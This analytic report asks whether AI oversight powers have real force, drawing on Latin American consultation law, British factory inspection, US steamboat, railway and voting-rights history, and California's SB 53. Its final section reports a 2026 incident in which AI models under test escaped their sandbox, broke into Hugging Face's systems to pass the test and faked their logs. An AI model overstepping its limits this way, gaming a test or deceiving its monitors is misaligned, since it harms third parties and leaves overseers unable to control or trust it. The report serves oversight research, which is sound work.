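# Formal oversight without real force: how to judge whether AI safety boards, audits, whistleblower channels and safety frameworks can constrain AI companies

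## What it means for an oversight power to have force

An oversight power is a recognised right to watch, question or stop what someone else does. Boards of directors hold such powers over executives, and regulators over companies. Some of these powers change what happens, but others stay in a statute or company charter for years without effect, and it is often impossible to tell which is which from the wording alone. Companies that develop advanced AI now operate under several such powers, many of them only a few years old.

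Prior consultation in Latin America is an older and better documented case. In 1989 the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted Convention 169, which requires governments to consult indigenous peoples before taking measures that affect them directly, such as opening their land to mining or drilling. Most Latin American countries ratified the convention, and many then passed their own consultation laws. *Understanding Institutional Weakness* (Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo 2019) cites the record of Bolivia, Mexico and Peru, which held 66 consultations on mining and hydrocarbon projects. All of them ended in approval. The laws gave communities a right to be consulted but no right to stop a project. Convention 169 itself requires little more. Governments must consult with the aim of reaching agreement, but for most large projects they do not need to obtain it (Jaskoski,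 *Environmental Violence Engaged*).

### Measuring force

Brinks and colleagues wanted to explain why rules on paper so often fail in Latin America, and they needed a measure of strength that would work for any set of formal rules. Theirs has two terms. The first, *po*, is the "preinstitutional outcome": what would happen if the institution did not exist. The second, *io*, is the outcome with the institution in place. Strength is the distance between them:

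S = io − po

For an oversight power, S is the power's force: the difference it makes to what the overseen (the person or organisation under oversight) does, whatever the overseer's title or legal standing. If all 66 projects would have gone ahead without any consultation, then io equals po for whether projects go ahead, and the consultation laws have zero force on that question.

The term po is hard to estimate because it is a counterfactual, the outcome without the rule, which nobody observes. The situation before the rule came in is only a rough guide to it. Some institutions exist to block a change that would otherwise come. Brinks and colleagues give the example of Chile after the Pinochet dictatorship, where courts sometimes struck down the ambitious proposals of reformist governments. An observer comparing before with after would see no change and might conclude that the constitution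 did nothing, even though it had blocked ambitious reforms. It is just as easy to overestimate an institution's strength. A country with no recent history of human rights abuses can sign a human rights treaty and comply perfectly, but its record is poor evidence that the treaty has any strength. The treaty's strength is better tested in a country with a history of abuses.

Force is also separate from benefit, since an overseer with great force can still use it badly. Brinks and colleagues measure an institution against its statutory goal, meaning the conduct it requires or forbids, and set aside the motives of the people who wrote it. For example, a mining company may support strict environmental rules because they drive out informal competitors. The rules are strong if the forbidden practices stop, even if the company's reasons were selfish and the rules do more harm than good overall.

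S is an absolute measure because the more obvious alternative, the share of its goal that a rule achieves, can favour weak rules that promise very little. If io′ is the outcome the rule is designed to produce, then io′ − po is the rule's ambition and S / (io′ − po) is the share of the goal achieved. Suppose that factories would prevent no pollution without a rule. One rule aims to prevent 10 tonnes a year and prevents all 10, while another aims to prevent 80 and prevents 50. The first rule ranks higher by share of the goal, with 100 per cent against 62.5 per cent, but the second ranks higher by S, with 50 against 10, because it prevents more pollution.

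Brinks and colleagues accept the relative measure for comparing identical institutions. They concede that a large gap between goal and result is also harmful, because a rule that people see broken every day may lose legitimacy and then political support. But the absolute measure is safer for judging oversight of a company, because a developer can truthfully report that it kept all its safety commitments without showing how much they required.

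### What 66 approvals do and do not establish

A record of unanimous approval is evidence that S is zero but doesn't prove it, for reasons that apply to most oversight records.

One is selection. Jaskoski describes research showing that states have withheld consultation especially where they expected indigenous peoples to oppose a project. In one of the chapter's cases, in Putumayo in southern Colombia, the interior ministry defined indigenous land and the area an oil project would affect so narrowly that it found no overlap between them. On that basis the state approved an expansion of 100 wells in 2014 without consulting anyone, although an earlier negotiation with nearby communities had set a limit of 39. In 2016 the Constitutional Court ordered a consultation and compensation for one of the communities, the Nasa, but let oil production continue. If governments elsewhere behaved the same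 way, the 66 consultations leave out many of the communities most likely to have refused. That would make the record look worse for the consultation laws, because they would not have been applied in the cases where they mattered most.

Approvals are also hard to interpret because communities wanted different things. Torres Wong (2019), in *El peligroso nexo entre la industria extractiva, los territorios indígenas*, reports that many indigenous participants came to negotiate with the government and the companies, and that only a minority of communities opposed extraction outright. Poverty explains much of this, and so does the fact that state agencies left communities so little room that they did not see refusal as an option. A community could therefore approve a project because it wanted the project on better terms or because it believed it could not stop it anyway, and a count of approvals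 does not distinguish between these reasons.

Consultation sometimes improved the terms of extraction. *Endogenous Participation* (Falleti and Riofrancos, 2018) counts 58 consultations over gas extraction in Bolivia between 2007 and 2017. The communities approved extraction every time. They also obtained compensation, which paid for schools, clinics and infrastructure, and in some places, such as Charagua Norte, they influenced the projects themselves. Charagua Norte was well organised, had trained environmental observers and could call on outside organisations for support. Falleti and Riofrancos conclude that consultation in Bolivia's gas sector had become a substantive institution, which the state enforced despite its leaders' reluctance. In 2015, after gas prices fell, the government issued decrees that shortened the process and capped compensation for environmental damage at between 0.3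 and 1.5 per cent of total investment, but consultations continued.

These findings are compatible once S refers to a specific outcome. In *Participation on the Edge*, Zaremberg and Torres Wong distinguish three outcomes that people hope for from consultation: preventing extraction, sharing its profits, and reducing state repression around it. In many cases, a consultation achieves one without the others. Consultation in Bolivia, Mexico and Peru had almost no force as a power to stop projects. It had some force as a forum for bargaining, but how much depended heavily on how well organised the community was. Brinks and colleagues find the same spread across the region. Some Colombian communities secured a veto over particular projects with the help of the Constitutional Court. At the other end of the range, consultation may have made S negative by drawing protest into a powerless forum, which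 made extraction easier than it would have been without a consultation law.

An overseer without force can do harm, because other people can stop trying to constrain the company themselves when they know the overseer exists.

### Insignificance, noncompliance and instability

Brinks and colleagues sort weak institutions by how S comes to be near zero.

**Insignificance** is the case in which everyone obeys a rule, but the rule requires nothing that would not have happened anyway. For example, Peru's 1993 constitution, written under President Alberto Fujimori, created a Constitutional Tribunal with many of the attributes of a serious check on government. The legislature then passed a separate law that required the votes of six of the Tribunal's seven justices to strike down a statute. Someone who read only the constitution would have missed this requirement. The government therefore needed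 only two loyal justices to protect a law, and its allies in the legislature chose the justices. The Tribunal could hear cases and follow its procedures while the government behaved much as it would have with no tribunal.

An institution like this can look healthy for a long time because there are no violations to point to. Its strength shows only when circumstances change and it obstructs someone powerful. If the Peruvian legislature had changed hands and faced justices chosen by its predecessor, the Tribunal might have begun to matter, or the new majority might have rewritten the Tribunal's rules, and nobody could have known in advance which would happen.

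**Noncompliance** occurs when a rule requires a real change but the change does not happen. France's parity law of 2000 required political parties to field equal numbers of men and women as candidates, and set a fine for those that did not. The larger and richer parties were able and willing to pay, so even if the state collected every fine, they would choose much the same candidates as without the law. In other cases officials do not apply the penalty. Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo recount in *The Political Origins of Institutional Weakness* that every southern state in the US had a law against duelling by the 1820s, but prosecutors rarely brought charges, and judges and juries were unwilling to convict because many of them shared the code of honour that the laws were meant to end. Sometimes officials want to enforce a rule but lack the inspectors, money or public cooperation to do it.

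**Instability** means that a rule changes whenever it would constrain someone powerful. The Dominican Republic once let presidents run for re-election without limit. It banned immediate re-election in 1994, allowed two terms in 2002, restored the ban in 2009 and returned to two terms in 2015. Each version was a real limit on paper, but Brinks and colleagues class the sequence as weakness because successive rule makers changed the rules to suit their preferences, even though term limits are meant to constrain presidents.

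A rule can change often without being unstable. Raising the minimum wage in line with inflation, for example, preserves the rule's effect, which inflation would otherwise erode. Reversals and successive reforms with opposite goals are better signs of instability. Brinks and colleagues admit that distinguishing adaptation from instability is partly a matter of judgement. This will be no easier with AI companies, because their changing technology gives them legitimate reasons to revise their rules often.

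Distinguishing the three is useful mainly because they need different remedies. Raising the fine does nothing when everyone already obeys the rule without giving anything up. If the problem is that nobody enforces the rule, making it more demanding won't help either. Neither change helps if the people under the rule can rewrite it next year.

### Formal and real authority

S measures the result of a power. An overseer can have every legal right it needs and still produce no result, and a second distinction, from economics, helps to explain how. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Those with formal authority often lack real authority. Shareholders have limited control over their board of directors, the top executives may dominate the board, and the executives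 often rubber-stamp projects that their divisions send up.

In Aghion and Tirole's mathematical model, a superior's lack of information is enough to explain this, without any weakness of character. The superior can always overturn a subordinate's proposal. But if the subordinate knows far more and the two want roughly similar things, a superior who intervenes blindly is likely to pick something worse. So the superior sensibly approves, and the subordinate ends up in control without holding any right to decide. The problem grows when the superior has too many matters to follow or too little time before a decision is due. It also grows when several superiors must all agree before they can intervene, as Peru's justices nearly had to under the six-of-seven rule.

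The members of a board that oversees an AI company may have the legal right to halt the release of a model but depend on the executives who want to release it for almost everything they know about the risk.

Real authority does not guarantee force either. An overseer with complete control over a decision may choose exactly what the overseen party would have chosen, in which case io equals po again. Conversely, a person with no right to decide anything can shift the outcome by knowing something that the decision-maker does not.

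### The institutions that oversee AI developers

This report covers four kinds of oversight power over frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

- **Company boards and trusts** hold the legal right to direct the company or to choose the people who do, and some developers have given part of that right to a non-profit or a trust with a public purpose.
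- **Audits** are examinations in which an outside evaluator, an organisation separate from the developer, tests its models or reviews its safety claims.
- **Whistleblower channels** are the routes by which employees can report a danger or a broken rule, inside the company or to a public authority, with some protection against retaliation.
- **Safety frameworks** are documents in which a developer publishes which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them.

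Public enforcers back these up and can turn some of a company's promises into legal duties. California's attorney general enforces SB 53, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

An oversight power has force over a decision if the decision would have been different without it. If a developer would have run the same tests and released the same model on the same day without an auditor, the audit had no force over that release, however accurate the auditor's report. We seldom know what a company would have done otherwise, so the practical way to judge a power is to trace it from the text to the decision it is supposed to change and look for the point where it would fail. The power has to cover the conduct that matters. The people under it must not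 be able to overrule or remove the overseer, or to change the rules once those rules start to constrain them. The overseer needs a way to find out what is going on, through its own access or through insiders who can report safely. The power also needs a usable penalty that is worse for the company than complying, and an enforcer willing to impose it on a company with money and political allies. A power can fail on any one of these conditions, even if it meets the others.

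## How four ineffective powers became effective

Lawmakers sometimes create an oversight power that does little for years, and then rewrite it. The industry and the abuse stay much the same between the first law and the second, so a reader can compare the two texts to see what changed. Between 1802 and 1965, lawmakers rewrote the laws on British factory inspection, American steamboat inspection, American railway regulation and the voting rights of Black Americans in the South in this way. The voting rights law has since lost much of its force.

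### Factory inspectors in Britain

The *Factory Act 1802*, Britain's first factory law, limited apprentices in textile mills to 12 hours of work a day and phased out their night work. Many of these apprentices were pauper children. According to the UK Parliament's history of factory legislation, the law's promoter, Sir Robert Peel, employed some of them himself.

To enforce the Act, the magistrates of each county had to appoint two "visitors" every year, normally a magistrate and a clergyman, neither connected with a mill. The visitors could enter any mill during working hours. An owner who obstructed them faced a fine of £5 to £10, while the fine for breaking the Act was only £2 to £5. Anyone who reported an offence within a month could claim half of that smaller fine.

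These powers of entry were serious, but according to the UK Parliament page, visitors were often acquaintances of the owners. The Act gave them no salary and no superior outside the county. They reported to the magistrates who had appointed them, and magistrates also tried the cases, so every step depended on the same local circle. The limit on hours also protected only apprentices, and as mills moved into towns, owners could instead hire children who lived with their parents. A further Act in 1819 extended protection to other children in cotton mills, but neither law had much effect, according to The Victorian Web, a reference site on nineteenth-century Britain.

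Parliament tried again with the *Factories Act 1833*. Section 17 records that the earlier provisions for visitors "were not duly carried into execution" and that evasion was partly due to the lack of officers with a special duty to enforce the law. The King would now appoint four inspectors, and the government would pay them. They could enter a mill whenever it was running, day or night, question anyone there on oath, and copy its records. They could order an owner to keep new records and send them in. They could also make rules that bound every mill and try offenders themselves, with almost no right of appeal. Twice a year they reported to a government minister.

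The Act still had large gaps. Four inspectors were responsible for roughly 3,000 mills. They could ask for assistants, but the *Factories Act 1833* barred assistants from the parts of a mill where manufacturing took place. Britain had no civil register of births until 1837, so the proof of a child's age was a surgeon's certificate that the child had the "ordinary strength and appearance" of a nine-year-old. Fines now ranged from £1 to £20, but an owner could incur only one penalty a day for each kind of offence, so overworking 50 children in a day risked the same fine as overworking one.

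Historians disagree about how much the inspectors achieved. The Victorian Web gives the usual view that this was the first effective Factory Act. The criminologist W. G. Carson argued that inspectors came to treat violations by respectable owners as normal business conduct instead of crime. In the 1980s the historian A. E. Peacock defended the inspectors' record in court, pointing out that most of their prosecutions ended in conviction. Peter Bartrip disputed this measure of success. Inspectors chose which cases to bring, so a high conviction rate may only mean that they brought the easy ones.

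The economic historian Clark Nardinelli raised a more basic objection, which concerns po, the outcome without the rule. He argued that child labour in textiles was already declining before 1833, and that new machinery and rising family incomes explain more of its long decline than the law does. If he is right, the inspectors could have done their job well and still made only a modest difference to how many children worked in mills. Their effect on hours is harder to judge, because nobody systematically recorded hours before they arrived. The second law clearly created an overseer who could find violations and act on them, but the size of S is very unclear.

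### Steamboat boilers in the United States

Steamboat explosions are better documented, because newspapers and shipping directories recorded them. States passed the first laws, starting with Alabama, which required inspections in 1826. Five other states followed, but Invention and Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective because each applied only to travel within one state. Many steamboat routes crossed state lines.

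In April 1838 all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded just after it left its landing in Cincinnati, and about 150 people died or went missing. Within three months Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, which required each boat to have a certificate, renewed every six months, that its boilers were sound. The boat's owner applied to a federal judge, who appointed an inspector, and the owner paid the inspector $5 for each inspection. The inspector had to make "a thorough examination" and state an opinion, but the Act did not specify any tests.

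Its penalties were harsh. An owner who ran a boat without a licence owed $500. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years of hard labour for manslaughter. In a lawsuit, a burst boiler counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains why so little came of this. The inspector's only income from the work was the $5 fee, paid by the person under inspection. Inspections were often perfunctory and sometimes fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could learn little by looking at a boiler without testing it under pressure. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

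*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a *Washington University Law Review* note, adds that people who understood boilers usually had money in the steamboat business, so judges struggled to find competent inspectors with no financial interest in it. The note attributes the failure largely to Congress's decision to leave the details of inspection for later, and makes the same criticism of S.B. 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Leaving details open can't be the whole explanation, because the British Parliament also left many to its inspectors in 1833. Parliament gave those inspectors the power to write binding rules, whereas the American law of 1838 gave nobody the job of filling in the details.

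Public anger grew again in 1852. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts more than 700 deaths from seven boiler explosions in the eight months before the new law. That figure may be too high or may include many deaths outside the western rivers, since Langlois and colleagues' data imply 238 deaths on those rivers in all of 1852. The U.S. Congress rewrote the system that August.

The new law required inspectors to fill each boiler with water and pump it to one and a half times its working pressure. It also capped the working pressure and let inspectors put a safety valve out of the crew's reach. The government now paid inspectors a salary, from $200 a year in Vermont to $2,000 in New York and New Orleans. Owners still paid for inspection, but the money went to the Treasury, and an inspector who took any other fee lost his post. If a board of inspectors refused a certificate,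 the owner could appeal to a supervising inspector but could not apply to another board instead.

The President appointed nine supervising inspectors to oversee the local inspection boards. They could visit boats and review the boards' work. If a supervisor reported a negligent board, the Treasury Secretary had to investigate and could remove its members. The U.S. Congress also began to require that engineers and pilots hold a licence and report every defect in their boat to the inspectors. Those who kept quiet lost their licence and could no longer work on passenger steamers.

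The table gives yearly averages for the western rivers, calculated from the figures in Langlois and colleagues.

| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838, before federal inspection | 3.4 | 29 |
| 1839–1852, under the first law | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1853–1860, under the second law | 0.2 | 3 |

Boats had been getting safer since the 1820s as boilermakers and engineers improved their methods. After accounting for this trend, the age of the fleet and crowding on board, Langlois and colleagues found that the 1852 law had a significant effect but the 1838 law did not. Their estimates imply that the 1852 law led to about two-thirds fewer explosions and about four-fifths fewer deaths than the trend would have produced. The 1838 law looks more successful in a simple before-and-after comparison because deaths per mile fell by more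 than two-thirds after it.

They also estimated po directly, by projecting the pattern from before 1852 forward as if Congress had done nothing. Multiplying that projection by the traffic on the rivers gives about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860. The actual number was 47. On these figures, S is a reduction of about 84 explosions in eight years, produced by a law that regulated the same boats for the same purpose as its ineffective predecessor.

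The estimate is rough because it rests on 36 yearly observations and several other things changed at about the same time. Better pumps kept water in the boilers while a boat stood at the dock, glass water gauges became practical around 1850, and in 1849 the Patent Office distributed 10,000 copies of a report on why boilers explode. When Langlois and colleagues tried dating the change to other years, they found no significant shift in 1848 or 1850 and weaker ones in 1854 and 1856. This fits the law's timing but does not rule out other causes.

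The law's effect also seems to have shrunk. The projected explosion rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853 but less than twice the actual rate in 1860. This may be partly because boats would have become safer anyway, and enforcement may also have slipped. In 1858, Scientific American's *Mississippi Explosions* reported frequent disasters after three quiet years and suggested that officials were not carrying out the law properly. When the law was new, the magazine had written that everything depended on the inspectors' ability and faithfulness.

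The worst failure came in April 1865, when a badly patched boiler exploded on the *Sultana* near Memphis. The boat was carrying more than 2,400 people north, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prisons, and more than 1,700 people died. According to the *Boiler Wrecks* note, corruption and fragmented enforcement had kept the boat running despite its known defects. In 1871 Congress put inspection under a stronger central authority.

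### Railway rates and the Interstate Commerce Commission

The steamboat inspectors of 1838 were weak partly because boat owners paid them. The first US railway regulators did not have this problem. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 created a commission of five members with six-year terms, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Act required railways to charge "reasonable and just" rates. It also banned secret rebates to favoured customers and restricted charging more for a short journey than for a longer one over the same line.

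The commission was weak because it could not enforce its own orders. If a railway ignored one, someone had to ask a federal court to enforce it, and the court could examine the facts afresh. Railways learned to withhold evidence from the commission and produce it in court, which made the commission's decision look ill-informed. The old rate usually stayed in force during the case, sometimes for years, so a railway gained from delay even if it eventually lost.

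Supreme Court rulings then removed much of the commission's remaining power. In *Counselman v. Hitchcock* (1892) the Court held that a grain shipper could refuse to testify about illegal rates because his answers might incriminate him. Congress passed a law the next year giving such witnesses immunity, and the Court upheld it in 1896. Two decisions in 1897 did more lasting damage. In one, the Court held that the commission could declare an existing rate unreasonable but could not set its replacement, so a railway could drop an unlawful rate and adopt one only slightly lower. In the other, *ICC v. Alabama Midland Railway*, the Court read the rule on short and long journeys so narrowly that competition between railways could excuse most violations. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in dissent that these interpretations left the commission unable to do anything effective. By 1905 railways had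 won 15 of the 16 cases the Court had decided under the Act.

The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the commission set a maximum rate when a shipper complained and the commission found the existing rate unreasonable. The order took effect without a lawsuit, after at least 30 days, and it was now the railway that had to go to court if it wanted to stop it. The penalty for disobeying was $5,000 for each offence, and every day counted as a new one. Congress also let the commission prescribe how railways kept their accounts and send examiners to inspect them, and it extended the law to oil pipelines, express companies and sleeping cars. In 1910 the Supreme Court accepted that judges should not overturn an order merely because they thought it unwise.

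The commission's decisions show the difference better than average freight rates, which fell by roughly a fifth during the 1890s, while the commission was at its weakest, and then stayed fairly flat. In 1910 Congress gave the commission the power to suspend a proposed rate increase before it took effect. In 1911 the commission refused the general increases that eastern and western railways had asked for, which it could not have done in 1897.

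The historian Gabriel Kolko argued that many railway executives had wanted federal regulation because it would protect them from price wars and hostile state governments. The historian Albro Martin argued almost the reverse, that the commission held rates so low after 1906 that railways could not raise the capital they needed. Martin's criticism implies that the commission had force. The two disagree about whom it served and whether it did any good, and the legal changes of 1906 do not settle either question.

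### Black voting rights in the American South

Black voting rights are the clearest example of a legal right whose practical force changed while its wording stayed the same. The Fifteenth Amendment, unchanged since 1870, forbids the states and the federal government to deny the vote on account of race, and it gives Congress power to enforce that ban. In Mississippi, about 67 per cent of voting-age Black residents were registered in 1867, when the US Army supervised registration, but under 6 per cent were in 1892.

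Violence and fraud had already kept many Black Mississippians from voting by 1890, when a new state constitution introduced a poll tax and a literacy test. An applicant had to read a section of the constitution or give a reasonable interpretation of it, and the local registrar decided whether the answer was good enough. These provisions did not mention race, and the US Supreme Court upheld them in 1898.

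Jackson Giles, a Black resident of Montgomery, challenged a similar scheme in Alabama. He sued on behalf of himself and more than 5,000 others, asking a federal court to order their registration. In *Giles v. Harris* (1903) the Supreme Court refused. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if the whole system was a fraud, as Giles claimed, a court could not cure it by adding more names to the list. He also doubted that a court could enforce such an order against the white population of a state. Giles had a constitutional right, evidence and a willingness to sue, but the Court told him to seek a remedy from Congress or from the people and government of the state that had taken away his vote.

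Congress gave the federal government power to sue over voting rights in 1957 and strengthened that power in 1960 and 1964. Progress was slow because a single suit could take the Justice Department thousands of hours working through registration records, and when it won, officials could switch to a registration test the judgment did not cover. In Mississippi, 6.7 per cent of voting-age Black residents were registered to vote in 1964.

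The Voting Rights Act of 1965 took these methods away from officials in the places with the worst records. Section 4 identified those places with a formula based on their use of tests and their low registration or turnout, and suspended the tests there. The federal government could send its own examiners to list eligible voters and observers to watch the polls. Under section 5, a state covered by the formula could not bring in any new voting rule until the US Attorney General or a federal court in Washington had approved it, a procedure known as preclearance. The state had to show that the rule was harmless. By 1967 Black registration in Mississippi had reached 59.8 per cent.

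The law was one of several causes. Civil rights organisers ran registration drives at great personal risk, and the courts were striking down poll taxes in the same years. But organisers had worked in Mississippi throughout the early 1960s, and registration had barely risen. A rise of 53 percentage points in about three years is difficult to explain without the suspension of tests and the federal examiners.

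That success later became an argument against the law. By 2004 Black registration in Mississippi, at 76.1 per cent, was higher than white registration. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) the Supreme Court cited figures like these when it struck down the coverage formula as out of date. Section 5 remained law, but without a formula it applied almost nowhere. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, looking at the same outcome in her dissent, compared the decision to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet. Within hours of the ruling, Texas announced that it would enforce a voter identification law that a federal court had refused to preclear.

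Section 2 of the Act remained. It applies nationwide and lets voters sue over discriminatory rules, including electoral maps that dilute the votes of a racial minority. In 2022, a federal judge found that Louisiana's congressional map probably violated section 2 because it lacked a second majority-Black district, and the state drew a new map with one. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new map in *Louisiana v. Callais* on 29 April 2026. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Court reasoned that section 2 had not required the second district, so complying with it could not justify the state's use of race.

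According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), the decision significantly narrowed when voters can bring such a claim. Justice Elena Kagan went further in a dissent quoted in the Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Undermines Black Political Participation in Devastating Ruling*, writing that making voters prove intentional discrimination "renders Section 2 all but a dead letter". The new standard also helps a state that can attribute its map to party politics.

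*Callais* affected Mississippi within weeks. Black voters had won a case over the districts that elect the state's supreme court, and special elections under fairer maps were supposed to follow. *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win* (Bedillion, 2026) reports that *Callais* wiped out the victory, although the plaintiffs intend to continue. Neither ruling brought back the literacy test, and Black Mississippians can still register. But judges removed the power to block new rules in advance and much of the power to challenge maps. As with the railway commission in the 1890s, they did so without changing a word of the provisions that remained.

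### The conditions that recur

Seven conditions separate the versions that worked from the versions that did not. None of the four histories demonstrates all of them equally well.

1. **The power covers the conduct that matters.** The 1802 limit on hours left out children who were not apprentices, and state steamboat laws stopped at the state line. The Voting Rights Act reached any change to voting rules in the covered states, including obstacles that nobody had yet invented.

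2. **The overseer is secure against the overseen.** A steamboat inspector in 1838 worked when an owner applied for him and lived on the owner's fee. Full independence was not necessary. The British inspectors of 1833 served at the King's pleasure, but a mill owner could not dismiss them. Nor was security enough, since the railway commissioners had it from the beginning.

3. **The overseer gets information that the overseen does not filter.** Factory inspectors could arrive at night and question workers on oath. The pressure test showed whether a boiler would hold, whatever its owner claimed. After 1906 the railway commission could open the companies' books, when previously it had often seen only the evidence they chose to bring.

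4. **Insiders can report what they know.** This has the thinnest support. The steamboat law of 1852 is the one clear example, and it compelled engineers and pilots to speak without protecting them from an angry employer. British factory law worked against reporting in one respect, because parents whose children worked illegal hours faced a fine of their own.

5. **The overseen cannot rewrite the rule.** Southern states could replace one barrier to voting with another, and preclearance stopped them. Mill owners, boat owners and railways lobbied over their laws but could not amend them alone, so the other three histories hardly test this condition.

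6. **The penalty can be used.** Its size on paper mattered less. The weak steamboat law of 1838 threatened ten years of hard labour, but inspectors in 1852 had the more practical power to withhold a certificate before the boat sailed. The railway and voting reforms both made the regulated party wait or go to court, where previously it had gained from every month of delay.

7. **Someone able and willing invokes the power.** Giles was willing, but the Court would not help him. After 1965 the Attorney General could act without waiting for a private citizen to sue. In 1833 and 1852 legislators made enforcement somebody's paid job, and on the steamboats they also made someone else responsible for checking that the inspectors did it.

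### What the four histories cannot prove

The reforms changed several things at once. Congress changed the steamboat inspectors' pay, their tests, their supervision and the crew's duties in a single law, so it is impossible to tell from the fall in explosions which change mattered most. Langlois and colleagues suspect the pressure test did, but it might have achieved much less if the inspectors had lived on fees from the owners. Randomised experiments can better separate such effects because they can vary one feature of an audit at a time.

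The effect of political support is even harder to separate from the effect of the law itself. Parliament and Congress passed the stronger laws after public pressure built up, and the same pressure may have led officials to enforce them and companies to behave better even before an inspector came. Some of the regulated businesses also wanted reform. According to Langlois and colleagues, western steamboat owners supported a new inspection system before 1852. The same law, passed by a reluctant legislature, might have been much less effective.

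The choice of cases is also biased. All four ended in a reform that people remember, so the sample leaves out weak powers that nobody repaired and second attempts that failed as badly as the first. It also leaves out powers that worked immediately, some of which may have lacked several of the seven conditions. Without those cases, nobody can calculate how often a power that meets all seven conditions succeeds. The *Sultana* sailed under a law that met most of them on paper. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding a power's likely weaknesses than for certifying that it will work.

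## Check whether the power covers the conduct that matters

The first check on an oversight power is to work out what it applies to by reading its definitions, thresholds and exemptions. This is easiest with a specific harmful event in mind, one that could plausibly happen or nearly has, and checking whether it qualifies under each clause. A summary of the law is a poor substitute for the text, because a requirement that "companies must report safety incidents" covers only what the law defines as an incident.

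### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 is a good law to practise on because a real event tested it in its seventh month. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

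California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year, according to the enacted text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of the catastrophic risks from using its models inside the company.

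All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user.

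A critical safety incident is then any of the following:

1. Someone without authorisation accesses, changes or takes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

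### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their ability accurately, and had tried to isolate the test environment from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the models escaped the environment, communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of a way to pass the test. The news site Mission Local, drawing on an investigation by the non-profit evaluator METR, reports that about 700 AI agents joined the attack and that agents faked parts of their own activity logs.

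Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests, and it said so publicly the next day. It later called the incident a "warning shot".

Whether OpenAI had to report this to California depends first on who and what SB 53 covers. OpenAI is a large frontier developer. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but the law covers trained models whether or not the public can use them. OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its most capable models at the time, so it very probably passed the law's computing threshold.

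The July intrusion doesn't meet the definition of an incident. The provisions on model weights and on loss of control require a death or injury, and nobody reported one, so neither applies, even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of its models. The provision on catastrophic harm comes closer because it lists unsupervised cyberattacks, but it requires harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and no report of the intrusion suggests anything near that. An escaped model could destroy $900 million of another company's property without triggering any of these three provisions, as long as nobody was hurt.

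The provision on deception is harder to rule out, since it does not require injury or damage, and agents that fake their logs seem to be deceiving their developer. The statute excludes some evaluations from this provision alone, and only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI also says that some of the unauthorised communication began earlier, in a training run in May.

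The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law does not specify how large an increase is material. OpenAI could argue that agents cheating on a test did not make mass casualties more likely. A critic could reply that models which evade their developer and attack another company are already doing two of the three things on the law's list.

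State officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the event. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the event "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. A court could still read the deception provision differently.

The reporting duty therefore did not require Hugging Face and OpenAI to disclose the attack, as they did in July. Days later, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and those did not trigger the law either. Any incidents that developers chose not to mention are more worrying, and as KQED pointed out, nobody in government can say how many there have been.

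Other parts of SB 53 may still apply to an event like this. A large developer's framework has to address the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight, and the developer violates the law if it doesn't follow its own framework.

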